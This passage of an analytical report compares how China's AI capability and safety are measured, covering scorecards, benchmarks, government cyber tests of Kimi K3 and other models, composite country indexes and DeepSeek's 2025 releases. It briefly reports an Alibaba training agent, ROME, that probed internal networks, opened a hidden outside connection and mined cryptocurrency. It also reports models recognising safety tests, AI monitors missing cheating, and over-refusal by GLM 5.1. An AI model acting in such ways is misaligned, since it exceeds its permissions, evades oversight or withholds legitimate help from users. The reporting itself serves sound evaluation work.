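But these documents show official priorities at the time, which researchers do not always share. *Import AI 422*, an issue of an AI research newsletter, summarises a Chinese evaluation of about 20 Chinese and Western models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The researchers concluded that models already pose some non-trivial weapons risks, and that reasoning models tend to be more capable and less safe. According to the newsletter, these results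 are similar to those of Western laboratories.

Official attention has also grown. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely and had launched what it calls its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported that China's AI regulator had identified loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

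The objection is therefore right about broad counts, but it applies to American papers as much as to Chinese ones. It is weaker against Concordia AI's narrower count, which rose almost fourfold in two years. To compare the two countries on severe risks, a compiler could draw 300 safety papers from each and have two readers sort them by type of risk without seeing which country each paper came from. The compiler should also report how often the readers disagreed, since ETO's researchers agreed on only three papers in four on a simpler question.

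## Rating Chinese developers and testing their models for safety

Counts of safety papers do not measure how carefully a company handles its own models. Scorecards rate developers mostly on what they publish, while tests measure how a model behaves, and the two can give very different results for Chinese companies. In 2026 an Alibaba model had the best of eight results on a Stanford safety benchmark, yet reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment.

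### Which companies the scorecards cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, assigned the grades. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, with an A worth 4.0.

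| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
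| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering gives reviewers more information to credit, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company answered. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so answering does not guarantee a much better grade.

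All three Chinese companies do better on current harms than on risk assessment. The current harms rating relies partly on benchmark tests, while the risk assessment rating relies on documents about each company's own testing.

Stanford University's scorecard covers fewer Chinese developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies on what they disclose about matters such as training data, use and monitoring. It included Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Both scored in the bottom half of 13 companies, according to Stanford University (2025). A developer's blog post, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, gives Alibaba's score as 26 out of 100 and DeepSeek's as 32. Meta scored 31 and Mistral 18, so low scores were not limited to Chinese companies.

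Seven companies wrote their own reports for that index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the raters prepared the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and three others. A company that writes its own report can point to documents that raters might overlook, especially documents in Chinese. Even so, Meta wrote its own report and scored a point below DeepSeek.

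Neither scorecard rates Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The Future of Life Institute considered a leaderboard of model performance on 11 April 2026, investment and region when choosing companies. Its results cover three Chinese developers, so their average grade does not represent Chinese developers as a whole.

The institute applied the same search protocols to every company but does not state which languages its staff searched in. The evidence sheets link to some Chinese pages, including Z.ai's privacy terms and a government notice on WeChat, so Chinese documents could count as evidence. Readers cannot tell how thoroughly the staff looked for them.

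The sheets also list answers about emergency response under Alibaba Cloud, apparently by mistake, since the company did not reply to the survey and the answers match Z.ai's. Reviewers still credited Z.ai with some incident-response capacity, so the mistake may not have affected its grade.

### Chinese law and voluntary promises

Chinese law requires developers to label AI content, assess security before launch and report certain incidents. Many American safety measures began as voluntary promises, although several US states have since passed laws. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, but it doesn't assign points for complying with a law or fixed weights to indicators, so each reviewer decides how much a legal duty should count.

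The indicator for reporting serious incidents shows the difficulty. The table compares the evidence for Z.ai and OpenAI.

| Evidence | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Chinese rules require providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities | California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Written policy to notify authorities if a model exceeds the company's own risk limit | Yes, the regulator | No |
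| Public reports on misuse | None listed | Eight since February 2024 |
| Sharing with other developers | None listed | Agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |

Z.ai has a stronger written policy than OpenAI, though OpenAI's public record is stronger. The Chinese rules mainly concern unlawful content, and the institute notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. Z.ai's policy on risk limits appears only in its survey answers. Its entry in the evidence sheet for this indicator describes only the law.

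Reviewers gave OpenAI a B− and Z.ai a D for information sharing, which covers ten indicators. The institute does not publish grades for individual indicators, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers gave Z.ai credit for its policy.

Chinese law helps Chinese companies more visibly on watermarking, which means marking AI content so that others can identify it. The evidence sheet lists "Yes" for all three Chinese companies because a 2025 national standard requires labels. It lists "No" for OpenAI's text because the company has developed a method but not deployed it. A legal duty doesn't prove that a company complies, although the Chinese government has acted against some that didn't. Checking a sample of outputs from every company would treat them alike.

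Some other indicators are hard for a Chinese company to meet. One gives credit for reporting to a process run by the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the institute notes that the Chinese developers are not based in a G7 country. But another indicator favours Z.ai, whose chief executive signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

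### Not done, not published or not found

A company with an empty cell in a scorecard may still have done safety work that it kept private or that the raters missed. The evidence behind the 2026 index contains an example of each.

| What a reader may conclude | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not do the work | Its own statement, or confirmation from someone with access | Z.ai answered that it commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing GLM-5 |
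| The company did the work but did not publish it | A private disclosure, or a later leak | Z.ai reported a test related to deception or autonomy, but the raters found no published details |
| The raters found nothing | A search without a result | The raters found no public mention of outside tests at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and neither company answered the survey |

For the private test, Z.ai fine-tuned a model for a dangerous task to see how capable it could become. OpenAI answered that it had not done this for GPT-5.5, although it had tested versions of the model that do not refuse requests. Z.ai also has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control, which it said it has not published because the field is changing quickly.

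A rough calculation shows how much unpublished work could change a ranking. Suppose Z.ai had unpublished risk assessments that deserved a C+, worth 2.3 points, instead of an F. Since the overall score averages six areas, it would rise by at most 2.3 ÷ 6 = 0.38, to 1.26, still below Meta's 1.32. If Z.ai also had an unpublished safety framework that deserved a C+ instead of a D−, its score would reach about 1.53, passing Meta but staying well behind Google DeepMind.

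A scorecard can reasonably mark companies down for secrecy, because the public cannot rely on unpublished tests. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Comparisons should therefore not present a low grade as proof that a Chinese developer did no testing.

### Benchmark scores inside the scorecard

Benchmarks avoid much of this problem, since testers can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute collected results from several benchmarks, three of which appear below.

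| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | CAIS safety tests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |

A different model leads each column, and two of the three leaders are Chinese. HELM Safety combines five tests of bias and harmful answers. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break common rules. The tests from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also cover honesty, overconfidence and attacks on AI agents. On average, Anthropic and OpenAI do much better than the Chinese developers. However, GLM 5.1 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on the honesty test (15.8 to 17.1, where lower is better).

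High refusal rates can be misleading. GLM 5.1 leads AIR-Bench but scores only 0.46 on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, compared with 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM 5.1 probably refuses many harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would not lower its AIR-Bench score.

Averages also need checking, because they may not cover the same tests. Gemini scored zero on the bias test in HELM Safety, perhaps because its answers were in the wrong format, and its published average of 0.87 leaves that test out. DeepSeek's average of 0.80 includes its low bias score of 0.49. Without that test, DeepSeek would average 0.89, slightly above Gemini.

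### American government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested a series of Chinese models, and NIST lists the evaluations. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and criticised their censorship. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

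Later evaluations focused more on capability. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

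The eight-month figure comes from a scale that combines results from many tasks. According to CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a gain of 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points lower would solve about 9% of them.

How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast American models improve. A model 267 points behind is eight months behind if American models gain 400 points a year, but only four months behind if they gain 800. Two evaluations can therefore report different lags in months even when the difference in ability is the same.

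The most detailed recent test is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British and American government institutes gave Moonshot AI's model two main tasks. The first was to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The second was to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

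| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on browser attacks | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The gap in the browser test is clear. The number of complete network attacks is weaker evidence, because with only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 40%. The network also had no active defenders, so even a complete attack does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

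Kimi K3 is a weaker attacker than the American models, which makes it less dangerous in this respect. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but the test gives no American refusal rate for comparison, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure what those models could do. The results therefore do not show that Kimi K3 is less safe than American models.

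It also matters who chose the questions. CADE notes that the DeepSeek evaluation was part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which orders agencies to look for security risks in foreign systems. A government programme that looks for faults in foreign models will find more faults in them than in American products unless it examines both equally closely. The measurements can still be accurate, and other researchers can repeat the browser test because it is public.

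### Comparison models, versions and languages

Most of the leading American models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. Many Chinese ones are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Comparing all leading models is the right way to judge which country has the most capable system, but comparing only open models is the right way to judge what criminals can run on their own computers. For that second question, Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 matters more than the gap between Kimi K3 and a closed American model.

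Test results can also depend on whether testers use a hosted or a downloaded version. The institutes published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based the overall cyber score on a single benchmark and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. A hosted service may also have filters that a download lacks. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the leading models that DeepSeek and Z.ai had released, so users can train those models not to refuse. A hosted version's refusal rate is therefore best treated as the likely upper limit for a downloaded copy.

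Language can change a refusal rate as well. Chinese rules require security assessments before launch, which gives developers a reason to tune their models for questions in Chinese. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests in Chinese and 70 of the same requests in English. An English-only test would give a refusal rate of 70%, which is accurate for English-speaking users but too low for most of the model's users in China. An American model could instead refuse more often in English. A fair test would put the same requests to every model in both languages, with a speaker of each language checking the translations.

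Software that grades the answers has to work in both languages too. When UK AISI tests whether models cheat, it uses an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A monitor that understood Chinese less well than English would miss more cheating by models that reason in Chinese.

### Tests by Chinese organisations

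Chinese organisations publish tests of their own, and these do not simply favour Chinese models. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. Risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined.

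CAISI had also found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. National bias is a less plausible explanation for that result because a Beijing organisation also rates DeepSeek as riskier than the leading American models. The two used different methods and may have tested different versions, so their agreement supports the finding that DeepSeek is riskier but not any estimate of how much.

Over a year, the highest risk score on Concordia AI's platform rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Each score is that of the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall. One new model could raise it even if every other developer's models became safer. An average for each country would be more useful for comparing China with the United States.

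Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tests for some of the dangers that worry Western researchers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines whether agents become unsafe as they add to their own memory and tools, and whether models try to copy themselves. The lab also observes agents in real online communities and proposes ways to reduce the risks. CAISI's recent reports concentrate on how capable Chinese models are, so a reader of the American tests alone would miss dangers that the Shanghai work covers.

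Good behaviour in any of these tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore safety laboratory, put Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or their continued operation. According to MEXC, which repeated a South China Morning Post report, Kimi K2.6 recognised the test 60% of the time, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The researchers linked DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, not better alignment. American developers check their own models for the same ability.

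### Access inside the laboratories

In 2026 the American evaluation organisation METR and several others began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. No Chinese developer appears to have announced anything similar. Outside testing before release gives evaluators much less access, but Z.ai reported none, and the Future of Life Institute found no public sign of it at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

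Chinese officials may see more than the public does. Z.ai told the institute that it has round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for emergencies, and state bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology test Chinese models. This doesn't establish how much access officials have to a company's internal records.

Outsiders have more access to some Chinese models than to American ones. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek V4 can study its internal calculations without asking permission, which is impossible with Claude or GPT-5.5. But a download contains no record of what happened during training, how staff use unreleased models, or whether managers ignored warnings.

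Testing a downloaded model would not reveal incidents that occurred during its training. While Alibaba was training an experimental agent called ROME, the agent probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. A company firewall detected the activity. The public knows about this because Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper. Similar events at other Chinese developers could go unreported, and without outside access nobody can estimate how many there have been.

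Outsiders also have limited access to American companies. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI employees had begun using the model. The institute found no independent review of internal safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. A comparison should describe the access each company gives, because "tested by outsiders" can mean two weeks with a finished model or months with internal data.

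### Incidents that databases may miss

Incident databases collect reports of harm caused by AI. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD both rely heavily on news reports, so the number of Chinese cases they record depends on which languages their staff, software and contributors can read. A database that finds Chinese cases only through English-language news will miss many that were reported only locally.

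The *AI Safety Index* lists an exposed database, a cyberattack, excessive collection of user data and the ROME episode as incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Every source it cites for them is in English. Its entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta rely largely on American lawsuits, which put internal documents and detailed accusations on the public record. Similar harm in China would be harder to find if it never reached a court or the foreign press.

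A compiler can estimate a database's coverage by drawing 50 AI incidents from Chinese-language news and regulators' notices, then searching the database for each one. If it contains 10 of them, it covers about 20% of such incidents, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If it lists 20 Chinese incidents in all, the true number is probably nearer 100. That estimate may still be too low, because serious incidents are more likely to appear in both Chinese and foreign news, which makes the database look more complete than it is. Incidents that Chinese media never reported would be missing from both lists.

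A raw count of incidents can't show whether Chinese AI is safer or more dangerous unless the compiler corrects for both coverage and the number of users. Microsoft estimates that China had 2.6 times as many AI users as the United States in early 2025, so equal numbers of incidents would mean a much lower rate per user in China.

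## Combining indicators into a country ranking

Patents, chips, dollars and safety papers have no common unit, so nobody can add them up directly to score a country. The compiler of a composite index instead selects indicators, rescales each one to a common range such as 0 to 100, gives each a weight, and adds the weighted scores. A missing or faulty Chinese figure can affect every one of these steps, and can also change the scores of countries whose own data is complete.

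### Selecting and rescaling

The first choice is whether to keep an indicator when some countries have no data for it. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) considered including the share of businesses that have adopted AI in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries. For Oxford Insights' *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, Miller and Stirling (2019) kept a dataset on open government data that did not cover China, because they found no substitute and thought the subject too important to drop.

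The usual way to rescale is the min-max method:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The table applies it to AI patents granted in 2024, with zero as the lowest value.

| Country | Patents granted | Score with China included | Score with China excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97,990 | 100 | – |
| United States | 15,920 | 16 | 100 |
| India | 530 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

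Excluding China widens the American lead over India from about 16 points to 97.

An undercount of China's patents would raise other countries' scores before it lowered China's. If the source recorded only half of China's patents, China would still have the most and score 100, while the American score would double to 32. China's score would fall only if the source missed more than 84% of its patents. On an indicator that China does not lead, such as private investment, any undercount of China lowers its score. Overcounting the leading country lowers every other country's score, which matters for patents because subsidies have inflated China's total.

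One way to make scores less dependent on the leading country is to use logarithms. Miller and Stirling did this for the number of AI start-ups because their source was skewed towards the United States. If a compiler did the same for patents, with one patent as the lowest value, the United States would score 84 with China included and 100 without it, while India would score 55 with China and 65 without it. The drawback is that China's sixfold lead over the United States would shrink to 16 points.

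The other way is to fix the top and bottom of the scale in advance. If 100,000 patents always earn 100 points, the United States scores 16 whether or not China is in the data. Someone still has to choose the limits, and a poor choice can squeeze most countries' scores into a narrow range.

### From one indicator to the total

An indicator's weight determines how much an error in that indicator affects the final ranking. Suppose an index has only two indicators, patents and another on which India scores 100 and the United States 60, whether or not China is included. At equal weights, India leads the United States by 50 to 38 when China is included, but the United States leads by 80 to 52 when China is excluded. To rank above India, the United States would need patents to carry more than 72% of the weight with China included, but only about 29% with China excluded.

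Real indexes spread the weight more widely. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses the min-max method, and its 2024 edition gave patents 3.3% of the total weight (11.43% of a research group that made up 28.57% of the total). Dropping China from the 2024 patent figures would add 2.7 points to the American total and 0.1 to India's. A difference of a few points could matter, since only 1.7 points separated Britain in third place from India in fourth in the tool's 2023 ranking.

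Four senior members of the AI Index team set the tool's default weights. Each gave every indicator and group a mark from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. The marks reflect data quality as well as the subject's importance. Job postings got zero because the data covered only 39% of countries, and education got a low mark partly because its data favours English-language courses.

This approach limits the harm from gaps that the team knows about, but it can leave a large weight on data that only looks complete. Two of the tool's infrastructure indicators, the number of supercomputers and their combined speed, come from the Top500 list, which China has withdrawn from. Together they carried 8.8% of the total weight, far more than patents did. Outdated entries are not blank, so the problem would not show up in a table of missing values.

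### Filling the gaps

The Vibrancy Tool replaces a missing value with the median of all the countries. For 2023, it had data on 83% of its 42 indicators for China and 98% for the United States, so China lacked seven and the United States one. Data on semiconductor exports was missing for every country, which explains the US gap and one of China's. China's other six gaps may be the five indicators from LinkedIn and the one on job postings, all of which lacked data for many countries.

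If so, the affected indicators carried 10.5% of the total weight. Better data could then raise China's score and lower the American score by at most 10.5 points each. The United States led by 70.1 to 40.2, so no values for those indicators could put China first.

Oxford Insights has treated missing data in several ways. In 2019, Miller and Stirling added up 11 indicators worth one point each and left missing scores blank, which had the same effect as a zero. China came 20th. They thought it belonged at or near the top and attributed its position at least partly to missing data. Readers can use the ranking table to test how much of China's position the missing open-data score could explain, if every other score stays the same.

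| Value used for China's missing open-data score | China's total | China's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as published | 7.37 | 20th |
| The average of its other ten indicators | 8.11 | 12th |
| The maximum of one point | 8.37 | 11th |

Even a perfect score would have left China outside the top ten. Either other Chinese figures were also missing or too low, or Miller and Stirling expected China to rank higher than it should have.

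By 2024, Oxford Insights was filling most gaps in a country's data with the average of its peers, the countries in the same region and World Bank income group, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. That method suits China badly because its 2024 peers included Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which have much smaller AI industries. In the 2025 scores published by Iida and colleagues, those three countries' results are poor predictors of China's.

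| Group of indicators | China's score | Average of Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 92.5 | 81.8 |
| AI infrastructure | 78.4 | 59.1 |
| Governance | 91.1 | 70.1 |
| Public sector adoption | 49.0 | 74.8 |
| Development and diffusion | 74.7 | 50.7 |
| Resilience | 77.3 | 44.7 |

The peer average is too low for China in five groups and 26 points too high in the sixth, so the method's errors don't all go in the same direction. Oxford Insights filled in individual indicators rather than whole groups, but the same problem would arise. It treated the United States differently. UCLA lists the United States among 11 countries for which Oxford Insights could not always use a peer average, because they had no peers or none with data.

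China's own earlier values, or related indicators that cover China, would give a better estimate. If a source covers China only partly, the compiler can apply the coverage formula before rescaling.

### Indexes that draw on Chinese sources

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares AI governance in 40 countries and ranks China first and the United States second. It uses policy documents, research output and records of AI incidents. Three of its four groups of indicators concern governance, while Stanford's tool gave policy and governance 11% of the weight.

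The two countries swapped places after the 2024 edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to looser American policy, including the repeal of a 2023 executive order on AI safety. A government that prefers light regulation would call this a policy choice rather than worse governance. There is also good reason to check the scores, because Chinese public bodies funded the index and its lead scientist is Yi Zeng of Beijing's AI safety institute.

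But a British index by Iida and colleagues also puts China ahead of the United States on governance, by 91.1 to 82.5. China ranks only eighth overall because the index covers much more than governance.

Missing data may also help China in Zeng and colleagues' AGILE Index. The index gives countries better scores for less exposure to AI risk, and it uses documented incidents as evidence of that exposure. If its records miss more incidents in China than elsewhere, China will look safer and score higher. Gaps can be assumed to make China look weaker only on indicators where a higher number is better.

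The index in *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4. It combines Western sources, including Crunchbase, LinkedIn and Stanford's AI Index, with Chinese sources that Western indexes seldom use, such as the National Bureau of Statistics, the education and industry ministries, the investment database IT Juzi and Tsinghua University's research catalogue, AMiner. It rescales the data using fixed limits.

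| Part of the index | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point gap between the countries. Li and Yin took part of the policy and governance score from the Oxford Insights index, so any undercount of China in that index carries over into their result, even though they also used Chinese sources.

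Social impact, the only part that China leads, needs equal caution. It draws on an industry ministry survey of AI adoption and on social media posts. Li and Yin also cite China's 51% share of new industrial robots, which partly reflects the size of its manufacturing sector. Without these two doubtful parts, the United States would still lead by 69 to 59 out of 100, so they do not explain its lead.

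Stanford's tool shows a much wider gap, with the United States at 78.60 and China at 36.95 in its 2025 edition, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The two indexes' scores are not comparable, because 59 points means something different on a scale with fixed limits than on one set by the leading country. Only their rankings can be compared, and both put the United States first.

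The drop in China's score from 40.2 in Stanford's previous edition does not show that China fell behind, because Stanford HAI changed the set of indicators for the 2025 edition. It plans another update by the end of 2026.

### Adding unlike things

Chatham House objects that these indexes combine things with no common measure. An earlier Oxford Insights index gave the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the rate of internet use. Seven of its ten indicators came from other indexes, which makes errors hard to trace. Even a single indicator can mix unlike things. A count of "AI players", for example, may treat a leading research university and a small start-up as equals. Chatham House adds that Western institutions compile a disproportionate amount of the data.

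The weights always express a judgement, because no fact settles how many patents are worth one AI law. Better Chinese data would therefore not answer this objection. For example, the standard 2023 ranking in Stanford's tool puts the United States first by a wide margin, but when the user adjusts for population, Luxembourg leads with 46.8 points and the United States comes third with 27.3.

There is still a case for using composite indexes. Puerta Pereira observes that they help governments find strengths and gaps, and a government can do that by looking at the separate scores. An index also applies one set of definitions to many countries, which few ministries have the staff to do. Without an index, officials would still combine the evidence, probably giving most weight to the figures they had seen last, whereas others can dispute an index's weights if they are published.

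The total score is most useful for showing large differences between countries. In Stanford's 2023 ranking, 30 points separated the first two countries, but only nine separated the third from the tenth. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can reorder closely grouped countries. Simple mistakes can also reorder them. The corrections that moved China down two places in the latest Oxford Insights index moved South Korea up from eighth, where Cruz reported it, to fifth.

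### What an index should publish

Readers need a country-by-indicator table that marks each value as observed, estimated or missing. Fattorini and colleagues give the percentage of data available for each country and each indicator, which is more than many publishers do, but these percentages don't show which Chinese values are missing. Publishers should also name any excluded countries next to an index's results. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a database of government-backed AI projects, states at the start of its methodology that it leaves out the United States and China.

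The grid should also give the source and date of each country's values, since one column can mix sources of very different quality. For example, the Chinese figure might come from a ministry and the American one from a private survey. The dates would make it clear which values are old, such as those from the Top500.

Finally, a publisher should recalculate the ranking without the indicators it trusts least. In the Oxford Insights index, the obvious one to leave out is public sector adoption. China scores 49, below the world average of about 54, but Iida and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited access to data on how China deploys AI. The low score could still be right, so readers should see the ranking both with and without this indicator.

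Anyone can calculate a rough version from the published scores. France's six group scores average 83.0 but its official total is 80.8, so the official total does not weight the groups equally. For simplicity, the last two rows below do.

| Calculation | China's rank | Countries ahead of China |
|---|---|---|
| Official weights | 8th | Seven, led by the United States and France |
| Equal weights, all six groups | 12th | Eleven, including Denmark, Norway and Spain |
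| Equal weights, without public sector adoption | 3rd | The United States and the United Kingdom |

The United States ranks first in every version. China's rank depends heavily on one doubtful score, so a publisher could reasonably report it as a range from 3rd to 12th.

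## Judging claims about an AI race and the policies that rest on them

An index can report China's rank as anywhere from 3rd to 12th, but a government has to make a definite choice about whether to sell chips, admit researchers or slow its own companies down. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Both arguments assume that the size of the gap between the two countries is known.

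### Four views of the missing data

People who want governments to follow foreign research more closely tend to worry about surprise. In a 2020 paper for CSET, Tarun Chhabra, William Hannas, Dewey Murdick and Anna Puglisi proposed a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology from public sources, because they thought the US government was doing too little of this. On this view, an undercount of Chinese AI work reassures officials, who put off spending and planning. When a Chinese product then appears that they did not expect, they overreact with rushed rules.

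Tessa Baker of CSET and researchers at MERICS expect missing data to push estimates up as well as down. Security officials get more blame for underestimating a rival than for overestimating one, so when information is scarce it is safer for them to plan for the top of the range. Other people then quote the top of the range as if it were the estimate. Companies and agencies that benefit when the threat looks larger have an incentive to repeat it.

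Others think the gaps matter little for judging who has the best systems, the question most people care about. Epoch AI considers the gaps in its own catalogue limited at the frontier. The leading Chinese developers publish model weights and English-language papers, and anyone can test their models. In one public comparison, which didn't require data from CNKI or a Chinese company register, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. Fudan University concludes from this result that the gap between top models has "essentially closed".

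There is also a case for leaving out unverifiable Chinese figures, as the Federal Reserve economists did when they omitted China from their chart of planned computing capacity. A blank shows readers that data is missing, whereas they will copy an unverified number without its warning. Local officials in China have reasons to exaggerate, and dividing a checked American figure by an unchecked Chinese one gives a ratio with an unknown error.

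### What DeepSeek had published by January 2025

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that many of them had only just heard of. The investor Marc Andreessen called its R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment". Investors seem to have gone from complacency to alarm even though little of the relevant information had been missing.

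| Date | What DeepSeek released |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2, with weights and a paper, at prices that led Chinese competitors to cut theirs |
| November 2024 | A preview of its reasoning model |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, with weights and a technical report that included training costs |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, with weights and a paper |

DeepSeek's papers were in English and its weights were on Hugging Face, and specialists had noticed. *ChinaTalk* published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder in November 2024, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy praised V3 on the day it came out. In an interview dated 5 February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *ChinaTalk* that his company had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer "for over a year" (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic's interest therefore went back to early 2024 or before.

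The case therefore supports Epoch AI's position on whether the information was available, but it also shows that available information helps little if few people read it. A fuller database would not have helped investors, who already had a month to read the V3 report, and an annual index would have been too slow.

DeepSeek had not published how many chips it owned, and people used very different numbers in place of that figure. The V3 report described a training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips that cost about $5.6 million. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, roughly 24 times as many. The first number counts the chips used for one run and the second counts the chips owned, which can be far more. The $5.6 million also left out earlier research and experiments, so people who compared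 it with an American laboratory's whole budget made DeepSeek look much more efficient than it was.

Nobody outside the company could verify the training cost, but anyone could check whether it was plausible. Training takes about six calculations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

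DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours. At that total, each chip would have performed about 330 trillion calculations a second, a third of its maximum 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. The reported figure is useful in a comparison even though it can't be verified, but publishing it without saying what it covers would mislead readers.

### The missile gap

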